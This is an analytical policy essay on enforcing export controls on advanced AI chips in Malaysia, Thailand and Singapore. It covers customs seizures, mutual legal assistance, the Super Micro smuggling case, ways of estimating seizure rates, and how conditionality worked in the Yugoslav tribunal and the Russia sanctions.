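The hardware in this case went to Malaysia, at least at first. On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company in the Megaspeed group, was not under investigation. He said there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

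Three days later his ministry issued a more careful statement, saying it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips and, if so, whether lawfully. It added that visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were part of regular monitoring and did not clear any company. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the same day that there was no indication Megaspeed had moved chips out of the country. He also said that neither Singapore nor the United States had sent a formal request, and that Malaysia would cooperate.

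Singapore says it sought information from the United States "and other destination jurisdictions". It doesn't name Malaysia, but it says the servers went there, so Malaysia was presumably one of those jurisdictions. Both governments could be telling the truth if Singapore's police phoned or wrote to their Malaysian colleagues but never sent a request through the official channel. A minister can then correctly say that no formal request has arrived, even though officials in his government have known about the matter for months.

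Malaysia didn't need a foreign request to look at its own customs records, but it may have lacked some relevant records. Importing AI chips into Malaysia requires no licence, and chips that left before the export permit rule of July 2025 would appear only in ordinary export declarations, which a smuggler could have falsified. Data centres also don't have to tell the government who their users are.

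The customs check might find nothing even if Chinese companies got all the computing power they wanted. CBS News cites a New York Times report that the chips stayed in Malaysian data centres, whose operators rented them out to users in China. An unnamed source told CBS News that Singapore's investigators suspect "some or all" of the servers went on to China. An inspector could test these accounts by counting the servers in Malaysia, which would take days. If the servers are all there, the inspector would next have to ask the operators who has been using them. That would take legal powers that Malaysia did not have when the ministry made its statement.

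### Why intelligence often stays out of court

A government may know that a company is diverting chips and still be unable to prove it in another country's courts. Intelligence agencies collect information to help officials decide what to do, and that information often comes from intercepted messages, informants or another country's spies. A criminal court needs to know where evidence came from, who has handled it and whether the accused can challenge it, but an agency that answers those questions may lose the source.

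Passing the material to a host state adds difficulties. The agency that collected it normally controls how it is used, so police who receive a secret report may be allowed to read it but not to show it to a prosecutor. If the material came from a third country, that country must also agree to its use. The host's judges may have no procedure for hearing secret evidence. In the United States, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve a summary in place of the original document. A court in another country can't apply that statute, and its own law may give the defence a right to see everything.

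Confidentiality agreements nearly ended the ICC's first trial. Prosecutors had obtained more than 200 documents about Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, on condition of confidentiality. Most came from the United Nations. Some might have helped his defence, but the prosecutors could not show them to his lawyers or even to the judges. In June 2008 the judges halted the case because a fair trial was impossible, and later ordered his release, though he stayed in custody during an appeal. The trial went ahead only after the United Nations and others agreed to let the judges see the material.

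The espionage claims about Alice Huang show that intelligence can fall well short of proof. The Straits Times reported that two sources told Reuters she was probably someone who shared information with Chinese intelligence rather than a trained spy, and that US agencies were still trying to determine the relationship. MeriTalk cites a CNN report that American officials disagreed about the evidence and that the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. China rejects the claims, Singapore says it never investigated her for espionage, and no court has tested the claims. Even if true, they would not show that anyone had lied to Super Micro about a server, which Singapore's prosecutors needed to prove.

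Intelligence is more useful when it leads the host's officers to evidence they can collect themselves. For example, American and British intelligence had followed the centrifuge parts that Italy seized at Taranto in 2003, but once Italian officers had opened the containers, the parts and their labelled boxes could serve as evidence without any secret source. For chips, the equivalent tip would give a container number, a warehouse address or a list of serial numbers, because customs officers need something more specific to inspect than a suspicion that a company is working for a foreign government.

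A host that receives a tip about a particular warehouse may want to know why it should search there, and a judge may have to approve the search on grounds that the police can state openly. If the tip is wrong, the host's officers will have broken into an innocent company's premises without being able to explain why, and the requesting party will find it harder to get the next search.

### How mutual legal assistance works

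The standard way to get evidence from abroad is mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally asks another to use its legal powers to collect evidence for a criminal case. Police can also share information informally, which is much quicker, but through this channel officers can only ask a company for its records. A formal request can lead to a court order that compels the company to hand them over.

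For server records held in California, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. Investigators and prosecutors in Singapore write a request that sets out the suspected offence, the facts, the records they want and how the records would help to prove the case.
2. Singapore's central authority, the office through which such requests pass, sends it to its counterpart in the US Justice Department.
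3. American lawyers check that the request meets US law. They may send it back for more detail, often about why the investigators think the records exist.
4. A US prosecutor obtains an order, and the company hands over the records or contests the order.
5. The Justice Department sends the records back with a certificate that a court in Singapore can accept. Singapore may use them only for the purpose it gave, unless the United States agrees to more.

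The United States and many of its partners have treaties that oblige them to help each other in this way. The United States has had one with Malaysia since 2009. Its cooperation with Singapore has relied on UN conventions, a narrow agreement about drug crime, and each country's own statutes, which allow help without always requiring it.

The process is slow. *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), the report of a review group appointed by President Obama, estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. That estimate is old, and simple requests can go faster, while contested ones can take years. At the average pace, a formal request sent on the day of the July 2025 meeting would have brought Super Micro's records to Singapore in May 2026, more than two months after Alice Huang left. Singapore's statement describes a meeting and repeated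 requests but doesn't say whether any of the requests were formal. If none were, Singapore is partly responsible for the delay.

Many states also require dual criminality, meaning that they help only if the conduct would be a crime under their own law too. Singapore's request would probably have met this requirement, because lying to a supplier to obtain goods can be fraud in the United States as well. But if American prosecutors asked Singapore for records about a re-export that involved no deception and broke only US chip rules, Singapore could refuse because it has no such offence. If there had been false statements, the prosecutors would do better to describe those in their request.

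An agreement on AI chips could remove that obstacle by requiring each party to treat a breach as a crime for the purpose of legal assistance. It could also require companies to preserve records as soon as a host asks, while the slower request for their contents is processed. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already requires a party to preserve computer data for at least 60 days when another party asks.

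The host also needs protection against a requesting party that withholds its evidence. When the host detains a person or seizes a shipment on request, the agreement could give the requesting party 30 days to supply enough evidence for a local judge to extend the detention. If it missed the deadline, the host could release the person or the goods without breaching the agreement. The requesting party would then have to work out what it could disclose before asking for an arrest. In many countries, 30 days would be too long to hold a person on a bare accusation, so a judge would need to see some evidence within the first few days.

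This would not have covered Megaspeed, because Singapore started its own inquiry and impounded the passport for its own purposes. For such cases, an exporting state could require, as a condition of each chip licence, that the supplier answer questions from the police of the country through which it sells. Super Micro could then have told Singapore what its customers had declared without waiting for two justice ministries. Suppliers would object that a hostile or corrupt police force could use the rule to obtain customer lists and prices. To meet part of that objection, the condition could cover only the named shipment and let the exporting state block an answer within a fixed time if it gives the host a written reason.

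## Stopping restricted chips at the border

Supplier records help police reconstruct a sale after the servers have left the country. Customs officers can stop the servers before they leave, and if they need an export permit, officers can hold the shipment without first proving who lied to the supplier. But officers have to pick out the right crate from thousands, and most of what they know about each one comes from a form the shipper filled in.

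### What the paperwork shows

The customs form gives a description, a weight, a value, the names of the sender and receiver, and a tariff code. The code comes from the Harmonized System, which nearly every customs service uses, but it is too coarse to identify restricted chips. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* explains that heading 8471 covers everything from tablets and laptops to AI servers, while AI graphics cards share heading 8473 with other computer parts.

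Trade statistics are also inconclusive. Taiwan exported US$1.87 billion worth of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with US$402 million a year earlier and US$3.4 million in March 2023. It would take an implausible number of laptops to produce that jump, so AI servers probably account for most of it. But the figures can't confirm this or show whether the machines stayed in Malaysia.

Comparing the entries on a customs form can help an officer spot suspicious shipments. A server with eight advanced chips weighs over 100 kilograms and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a heavy and very valuable consignment of "parts" from an unknown trader is worth inspecting. This check only works if the shipper declared the true weight and value.

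A government can also make the code more specific, because the international system fixes only the first six digits and each country may add its own. Malaysia could create a separate line for servers above a chosen TPP, and honest importers would then identify themselves. The trade minister, Johari Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked Washington for a list of buyers. Malaysian customs presumably has the name of every company that declared an imported computer, but the code doesn't show which of them bought AI chips.

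Cargo in transit is harder to check. Much of it passes through a free zone, an area at a port or airport that the law treats as outside the country for customs duty. Companies can land goods there, store or repack them and send them on without paying duty, usually with less paperwork than imports need. The host state's criminal law still applies inside the zone, but the state's officers see less of the cargo.

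### Why transit states search so little

Customs services in many countries exist largely to collect duty, and they collect none on cargo in transit. If the cargo is dangerous, the harm usually occurs at its destination, so a search mainly benefits another government while delaying the host country's own freight companies.

Inspections are expensive for traders because they delay cargo. In *Time as a Trade Barrier* (2013), David Hummels and Georg Schaur used American import data to estimate that each extra day in transit costs a trader as much as a tariff of 0.6% to 2.1%. On a cargo worth RM50 million, that would be RM300,000 to RM1 million a day. A freight company that expects delays in Kuala Lumpur can book through Bangkok or Singapore instead, so officials at each hub have a reason to avoid a reputation for inspecting cargo.

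Customs services therefore search selectively. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime has estimated that inspectors check less than 2% of the world's sea containers. Freight handlers screen air cargo for explosives, but they can't tell from those scans whether a server needs a permit.

### Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that these movements now required a permit. This gave officers a legal reason to inspect shipments of these chips. The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, the law that followed the centrifuge affair. Under this catch-all clause, anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that an unlisted item will serve a restricted activity must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting it, transhipping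 it or bringing it into the country in transit.

The accompanying directive, which MITI (2025) updated that December, lists nine categories of chips, computers and communications or security equipment. The codes closely follow the American ones. Malaysia's 3U090, for example, corresponds to 3A090 in the US rules. According to the directive, anyone who falsely declares these items may face enforcement under the Act.

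MITI's announcement said that all such shipments need a permit, which goes further than section 12, the clause behind it, because that clause depends on what the trader knows or suspects. Law firm Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* also ties the clause to weapons of mass destruction, and a defence lawyer could argue that a Chinese company running a chatbot makes no weapons. w.media's *Malaysia’s chip restrictions still stay despite lifting of ban* plausibly argues that traders can't plead ignorance without having checked the buyer, since MITI has put them on notice, and that they should keep records of the check. Adding the chips to the control list would remove both doubts, because listed goods need a permit whatever the exporter knows.

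The permit applies only to chips that are leaving or passing through. Importers need no licence, so officials have no list of arrivals to compare with departures.

A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips may have slipped through this gap. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte lawfully delivered it to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the rack later turned up in a Shanghai data centre and that Gigabyte traced it by its serial numbers. Gigabyte said it had signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations. The permit rule was already in force, so anyone who sent the rack from Malaysia to China without a permit presumably broke it. Yet the article also says that Malaysia admits having no specific law against re-exporting chips. That admission is hard to reconcile with the permit rule, unless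 officials share the doubts about its legal basis.

### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport on 5 June 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that the cargo documents listed them as "computer components" and gave Malaysia as a transit point on the way to another Asian country. Customs valued the cargo at RM52.9 million and confiscated it.

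On 15 October, officers found 30 more servers in the same zone, this time described as "electronic components". They were worth RM49.5 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. Both cargoes had arrived from abroad and were due to leave again, so a law that covered only exports of Malaysian stock might have missed them.

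The October servers were worth RM1.65 million each and the June ones about RM735,000, which suggests different models. Customs has not named the chips or said where they came from or where they were going. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* describes China as the most likely destination.

Customs linked at least five cases to one syndicate and put the total seized at more than RM100 million, or about US$25 million. The June and October seizures alone total RM102.4 million, so either the other three cases were very small or the official total is a rough minimum. To assist its inquiry into each of the two known cases, customs called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment. AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips* notes that no arrests had been reported as of 28 October.

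Customs also didn't explain why its officers chose those consignments. If their own risk checks identified the shipments, they can probably find more, but if a foreign government or a rival smuggler tipped them off, they may not find others without another tip.

Corruption could undo either method. In January 2025, anti-corruption investigators arrested 14 people, including six customs officers, over untaxed vapes at the same airport's cargo centre. They suspected officers of taking thousands of ringgit per container to let goods past the scanners, according to Malay Mail's *MACC nabs 14, including customs officers, in RM8m vape smuggling bust* (2025), which reports no convictions. A chip smuggler could afford a much larger bribe, since one of the October servers was worth more than all the cash seized in the vape case.

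### A company in Bangkok

In Thailand, suspicion fell on OBON, a Bangkok buyer with links to the country's national AI initiative. AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* relays a Bloomberg story of 8 May 2026, based on unnamed sources, which identified OBON as the company American prosecutors call "Company-1" in the Super Micro case. Reuters could not reach OBON for comment. The sources named the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of the final customers. Alibaba said it had no business with OBON or Super Micro and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

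Neither AsiaOne nor a later comparison of Southeast Asian governments by Eco-Business mentions a Thai raid, seizure or charge, though Thai police may have opened an inquiry without announcing it. The measures that affected Thailand came from abroad. Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Scandal Highlights Geopolitical Battle Over AI and Chip Exports* (2026) reports that from 19 November the United States required individual licences for shipments of high-end chips to Thailand. A week later, Nvidia told Dell, Super Micro and other partners to suspend server deliveries, according to the same outlet's *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

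Eco-Business argues that governments in the region mostly lack expertise rather than political will. That is a fair point about tracing a company's ownership through several offshore registries, but Thailand and Malaysia also faced different tasks. Malaysian officers stopped crates that belonged to an alleged smuggling ring, while Thai police would have had to investigate a company close to a national project, starting from an American indictment that doesn't name it.

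### What prosecutors allege and what they have proved

The largest figure in any of these cases comes from the Super Micro indictment, which the US Justice Department unsealed in March 2026. The indictment accuses three men of conspiring to send AI servers to China without licences: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor.

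According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company bought about US$2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They specifically say that at least US$510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025, though news reports often describe the full US$2.5 billion as smuggled. They also allege that Sun helped set up non-working copies of the servers so that a US inspector would believe the real ones were still in storage.

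Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. Tom's Hardware reports in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive. No court has found that servers worth US$2.5 billion, or even US$510 million, reached China, or that OBON or Alibaba received any of them.

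A smaller case offers firmer proof. Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from the Houston area, pleaded guilty to smuggling US$160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that prosecutors called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case. Prosecutors also said the authorities had seized millions of dollars' worth of chips and stopped about US$100 million more from leaving the country.

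Other cases are still only allegations. Kozlowskyj's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes one from March 2026 involving 750 servers worth about US$170 million. By November, the US government had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

Independent researchers' totals vary widely depending on their method. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth US$13.4 million in all, or about US$268,000 per shipment. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth US$1.7 million, in about six months.

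C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the flow. Its count would miss cargoes shipped under a false description, like the two at Kuala Lumpur. The method may also over-represent small consignments, since the Kuala Lumpur cargoes were worth more than 40 times as much as the average shipment C4ADS found.

The research institute Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The source for this figure is *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site that does not explain how Epoch reached it. The top of the range is more than five times the bottom, so even specialists are very uncertain about the total.

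### Why 1% is not a seizure rate

The US$25 million that Malaysian customs seized equals 1% of the US$2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment, but this percentage doesn't measure the share of smuggled chips that customs catches. The seizures took place in 2026, while the servers in the alleged scheme were bought in 2024 and 2025. Reports link the buyer to Bangkok, and nothing shows that the servers passed through Kuala Lumpur airport. The US$2.5 billion also covers everything the buyer purchased, including any servers that never went to China.

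The result depends on the comparison. The same US$25 million is about 5% of the US$510 million that prosecutors say was diverted. If each of the 102 seized servers held eight chips, a common number, the two big seizures totaled 816 chips, less than 0.3% of Epoch's lowest estimate.

A true seizure rate would be

seized ÷ (seized + got through)

for the same goods, place and period. Customs knows the first number. It could estimate the second by opening some consignments at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200,000 consignments of computer equipment pass through an airport in a year. Officers open 2,000 of them at random and find one with smuggled chips. The best estimate is then 100 such consignments a year. If ordinary targeted checks stopped five, the seizure rate would be about 5%.

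However, an estimate based on one find is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 consignments to about 557, so the true rate could be anywhere from just under 1% to more than 60%. Customs would get a better estimate for the same effort by sampling heavy, valuable consignments from new traders more often and then correcting for the oversampling.

Officials could use a different method for chips that Malaysia imports for its own data centres. If they had the suppliers' list of buyers and serial numbers, they could subtract the chips they find in data centres, those still in storage and those with export permits. Any chips left on the list would be missing. Johari's request to Washington could make this possible, but the list would not cover cargo in transit, which no supplier recorded as a sale to Malaysia.

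A finished prosecution can also provide an interception rate for one scheme, because the smugglers' own records show what they shipped. In the Hsu case, the prosecutors' figures suggest that the authorities stopped well over half of US$160 million worth of chips. That share is probably far above average, because undetected schemes are never prosecuted.

### Reading a rise in seizures

The number of seizures depends on both how much smugglers send and how well officers search. The invented figures below show how the same rise in seizures can have opposite causes.

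| Situation | Shipments attempted | Share stopped | Seizures | Shipments that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| More smuggling, same checks | 200 | 5% | 10 | 190 |
| Same smuggling, better checks | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Better checks that deter smugglers | 40 | 10% | 4 | 36 |

Seizures double in both the second and third rows, although the restriction is failing in one and working better in the other. Seizures fall in the last row, where enforcement works best. A requesting party that rewards a host for each seizure would therefore reward it less when enforcement works best.

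Malaysia's rise also started from a low base. In 2025 it investigated reports of illicit trade in advanced chips and said it found no evidence of any. Officers had no permit to ask for until July of that year, when the requirement began. The 2026 seizures still mark real changes in a country that smugglers of centrifuge parts once found convenient. They show that officers can recognise these servers and will use the new power on transit cargo inside a free zone, and that the government is willing to announce it.

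The seizures are weaker evidence about deterrence. Suppose a smuggler pays US$100,000 for a server and can sell it in China for US$150,000. If losing the cargo is the only penalty, smuggling is profitable on average as long as customs stops fewer than one shipment in three. At a 5% seizure rate, the smuggler would still make an average of US$42,500 per server. Only the prospect of prison or losing a business would change that calculation much, so the lack of reported arrests by late October is more worrying than the small number of seizures.

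The price of restricted chips in China can also help show whether border checks are making smuggling harder. If they are, the gap between that price and the price in unrestricted markets should widen, unless Chinese buyers have found a substitute or the United States has licensed more sales. Tracking that gap alongside the number of convictions would reveal more about Malaysia's border than counting seized servers.

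## Changing what compliance is worth to the host government

A host state spends money on searching crates and prosecuting smugglers, and sometimes loses an investor as a result, so its government needs a reason to keep enforcing the restrictions. A requesting party can supply one through conditionality, which means making a benefit or penalty for the host depend on whether it enforces. In the earlier inequality, *p* × *F* + *B* > *D* + *X*, the requesting party can offer a larger benefit (*B*), threaten a larger penalty (*F*), make the penalty more likely (*p*), or pay part of the host's domestic costs (*D*).

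### How each instrument reaches the host

Accession conditions give an organization leverage over governments that want to join it. The European Union (EU) admits new members in stages, and every existing member must agree at each stage, so any one of them can hold up a candidate until the candidate meets a demand. Most of this leverage ends when the candidate joins. Hungary, for example, had been a member for two decades when it declined to arrest Netanyahu.

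Aid conditions are a smaller incentive but easier to repeat. A donor's parliament sets a date by which a minister must certify that the recipient has cooperated, or the money stops. The pressure falls on the recipient's finance ministry, which has to fund the budget, and on people who depend on the aid but had no part in the decision.

Trade terms work through exporters, who complain to their ministers when they lose access to a market. Better trade terms can also reward compliance. Mondaq's *Carrot And Stick Export Controls* describes how the US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped some licence requirements in December 2023 for countries with effective controls of their own on biological goods, which removed more than 1,000 licence applications a year. The benefit is modest, but it goes directly to the companies that a country's own controls inconvenience.

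Penalties on firms and banks can work even if the host government does nothing. Most banks outside the United States keep accounts with American banks to make payments in dollars. A foreign bank loses much of its international business if the US Treasury bars it from holding such accounts. A bank that fears this will refuse suspicious customers without waiting for its government to act. It will usually refuse some honest customers too, because checking their payments would cost more than the bank earns in fees.

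A supplier can also withhold the goods themselves if the host needs them and can't easily buy them elsewhere. A licence requirement works better than a ban for this purpose because officials can approve more or fewer applications as the host's conduct changes.

Money for staff and training by itself seldom persuades a host government to comply, but it makes the other instruments fairer and removes an excuse for not complying. The United States combined help and pressure in this way over Malaysia's export control law.

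The ICC has had little such backing. Open Society Foundations' *From Spectators to Champions* (2022) recounts that a rapporteur for the court's member states drafted a plan to make aid conditional on arrests, but the members couldn't agree to it. By 2022 the judges had formally reported states for non-cooperation 15 times, nearly always over Sudanese suspects, and the members' weak reaction made the judges reluctant to report more. An earlier court that also had no police did much better.

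### The 161 people indicted by the Yugoslav tribunal

The UN Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993, during the wars there, and obliged every state to cooperate with it. The tribunal indicted 161 people for war crimes and related offences. Serbia arrested the last fugitive among them, Goran Hadžić, in July 2011.

Police did not arrest all 161 people. Courts convicted 93 of them and acquitted 18, counting appeals and retrials that finished as late as 2023. The tribunal sent 13 to national courts in the region. The other 37 cases ended without a judgment because prosecutors withdrew the charges against 20 people and 17 died, ten of them before reaching The Hague.

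Foreign soldiers accounted for only part of the result. Under the 1995 peace agreement, about 60,000 NATO-led troops entered Bosnia with authority to detain the tribunal's suspects. NATO told them to detain only suspects they came across during their normal duties. For a year and a half they detained nobody, although journalists found several suspects living openly. The governments that sent the troops feared casualties and reprisals.

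British troops made the first arrest in the town of Prijedor on 10 July 1997 and shot dead a second suspect there who had opened fire. By the end of 2004, NATO-led forces had detained more than two dozen people. They never caught the two most wanted men: Radovan Karadžić, the wartime political leader of the Bosnian Serbs, and Ratko Mladić, their military commander. Both eventually hid in Serbia, where NATO had no right to look for them.

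Like local ministers, some of the governments that demanded arrests were reluctant to accept the risks of making them, even though they had soldiers on the ground with legal authority and plenty of firepower. They found it easier to apply economic pressure. In 1997 the United States opposed international loans to Croatia, which had influence over the Bosnian Croats, and that October ten Bosnian Croat suspects flew to The Hague together.

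### Serbia's surrender of Karadžić and Mladić

Serbia's cooperation came in bursts, often close to a decision in Brussels or Washington.

| Date | What the EU or the United States did | What happened in the hunt for suspects |
|---|---|---|
| March to June 2001 | US aid law set a deadline of 31 March; donors scheduled a conference for 29 June | Serbia arrested its former president Slobodan Milošević on 1 April and sent him to The Hague on 28 June |
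| Early 2005 | The European Commission assessed whether to open talks on an association agreement | More than a dozen suspects surrendered |
| May 2006 | The EU suspended the talks because Mladić was still free | Mladić remained in hiding |
| May to June 2007 | The EU resumed the talks | A new Serbian government took office, and police caught a general close to Mladić |
| April 2008 | The EU signed the agreement but kept it from taking effect | Karadžić and Mladić remained in hiding |
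| July 2008 | The agreement stayed frozen | Serbia arrested Karadžić |
| December 2009 to October 2010 | The EU let the trade terms take effect, then tied further progress to full cooperation | Serbia applied for membership and raised its reward for Mladić |
| May 2011 | EU governments awaited the tribunal prosecutor's next report | Serbia arrested Mladić |
| March 2012 | The EU made Serbia an official candidate | No suspects remained at large |

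The timing suggests that the conditions mattered, but they didn't work on every government. In 2006 the EU withdrew a large benefit, and the cabinet of Vojislav Koštunica still didn't hand over Mladić. A more strongly pro-European government took office in July 2008 and replaced the head of the civilian intelligence service. Four days later, Serbia announced the arrest of Karadžić, who had been living in Belgrade under a false name.

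The prospect of EU membership was a main issue in Serbia's 2008 election, and the winners had promised to pursue it, so crediting the voters does not rule out the EU's influence. Most likely, the EU's offer influenced only politicians who already wanted membership, and even they needed control of the security services before they could comply.

Compliance was politically risky at home. In March 2003 a sniper shot dead Zoran Đinđić, the prime minister who had sent Milošević to The Hague. His killers came from organised crime and a special police unit, and some of them feared extradition or opposed the tribunal. Later ministers could hardly ignore the assassination, which helps explain why they needed a much larger benefit than a year's aid to comply.

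The tribunal's chief prosecutor reported to the Security Council every six months on whether each state was cooperating. EU governments relied on those reports to judge Serbia's cooperation, so Serbian diplomats had no separate standard to negotiate in Brussels.

The demand was less steady than it appears in hindsight. The EU signed the 2008 agreement days before Serbia's election to help the pro-European parties, even though both men were still free. The Netherlands then blocked the agreement from taking effect for more than a year. Dutch peacekeepers had failed to prevent the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, for which Mladić was wanted, so ministers had domestic reasons to hold out.

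The effect didn't extend much beyond the 161 names either. Serbia later refused to hand over two nationalist politicians accused of contempt of the tribunal, and the judges reported the refusal to the Security Council. The EU had held up Serbia's progress over Mladić, but it did not do so over these two.

Mladić was arrested almost sixteen years after his indictment. That was late for the victims, but he could still stand trial. A shipment of AI chips loses most of its military and commercial value within a few years, so enforcing chip restrictions that slowly would achieve little.

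### Banks and goods diverted to Russia

Pressure on banks can work much faster. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the EU and their partners banned exports to it of many dual-use goods. They later identified 50 tariff categories of goods that Russian weapons makers most needed, including chips, radio parts and machine tools. Russia kept buying these goods through other countries. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of such battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% below their pre-sanctions level.

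On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114. It let the US Treasury cut off foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry, even if they had broken no law in their own countries. In June 2024 the Treasury widened the definition of that industry to cover nearly every Russian company and person it had sanctioned over the war.

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so the evidence comes from its trading partners. The earlier figures below are from the Financial Times for Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bloomberg for Kazakhstan and EU trade statistics for Kyrgyzstan. They measure different things, so only comparisons within a row make sense.

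| Country | Before the threat to banks | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | US$158 million worth of high-priority goods to Russia and five of its neighbours in the first nine months of 2023, three times the total a year earlier | Exports of all goods to Russia fell from about US$10.9 billion in 2023 to about US$8.6 billion in 2024 |
| UAE | Electronic parts to Russia rose sevenfold in 2022, to about US$283 million | Banks closed accounts and delayed payments; official figures are too sparse to measure the effect |
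| Kazakhstan | Advanced chips to Russia rose from US$12,000 in 2021 to US$3.7 million in 2022 | The EU's sanctions envoy reported a sharp fall in re-exports of high-priority goods |
| Kyrgyzstan | EU exports to the country grew roughly tenfold between 2021 and 2023 | EU exports to it stayed several times above the pre-war level in 2024 |

Turkey reacted almost at once. Reuters reported that Turkish exports to Russia in January 2024 were 39% lower than a year earlier because Turkish banks had become nervous about Russian payments. This figure covers all goods, so it includes lawful trade that the banks no longer wanted to handle. Later in 2024, after American warnings, Turkey's customs service blocked exports to Russia of US-origin goods in the high-priority categories.

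Kazakhstan introduced online tracking of goods crossing its territory in April 2023, before the threat against banks, so the threat cannot explain the whole change there.

Some of the trade came back by other routes. Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment found that monthly exports of the high-priority goods to Russia from China, the largest supplier, fell from more than US$600 million in December 2023 to roughly half that by the spring. But Russian buyers then turned to small regional banks with little American business and to arrangements that offset one payment against another. Trade also moved to India, whose exports of restricted technology to Russia reached US$95 million in July 2024, after about US$60 million in each of April and May, Bloomberg reported.

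Kyrgyzstan remained a problem, and in January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned one of its banks, Keremet Bank. In 2023 the EU had given itself the power to ban sales of particular goods to a whole country that re-exported them to Russia. The European Commission first proposed using that power almost three years later, in February 2026, to ban sales of certain machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan. The delay gave traders time to find other routes.

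The higher price is the clearest lasting effect. Researchers at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies estimated in 2025 that China's prices for export-controlled goods sold to Russia had risen by 87% since 2021, compared with 9% for the same goods sold elsewhere. Russia still got many of the parts, but each rouble bought fewer of them. That may satisfy a requesting party that needs to slow a rival, but it will not satisfy one that needs to keep every dangerous item out of a country.

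### The US rule of 19 November 2026

The United States has now applied this kind of pressure to countries that receive AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts data centres that serve Chinese companies and requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The stated reason for the licence requirement is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary may add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

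A company needs no licence to receive the chips if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. In return, the exporter must file monthly reports listing the parties, products and shipping dates, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026), a Brazilian account of the rule. Amazon's data centre in São Paulo can therefore keep receiving chips, while a Brazilian competitor must apply for each transaction and wait.

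When BIS reviews an application, it considers how well the host country's export controls work and how much its authorities cooperate, as Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) reports. This is a clear case of conditionality, since a local company's chances of approval depend partly on how the country's customs service acts.

The rule also contains a threat to governments. The Commerce Department says it will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" and will consider:

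- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign people and companies involved.

Import restrictions could hurt most, because they would affect exporters who have nothing to do with servers, such as those selling furniture or coffee. A lower status could affect access to many other kinds of American technology. Licence requirements are a weaker threat to the five countries already listed, because those countries already face them.

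The department promises only to "consider" these steps, so it is free to do nothing. The passage gives no test for whether a government has tolerated evasion or simply missed it, so it is unclear whether a country with two inspectors and a determined smuggling ring would qualify. It also gives no test for leaving the list of five.

The UAE, by contrast, received "enhanced favorable treatment" in a separate rule that BIS published in July 2026, and licence applications for it now carry a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Deals and investment can evidently improve a country's treatment, even if Russia had been obtaining electronics through it. Other governments, such as Indonesia's or Brazil's, might conclude that they would do better to negotiate with the White House than to hire customs officers.

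### How the hosts have responded

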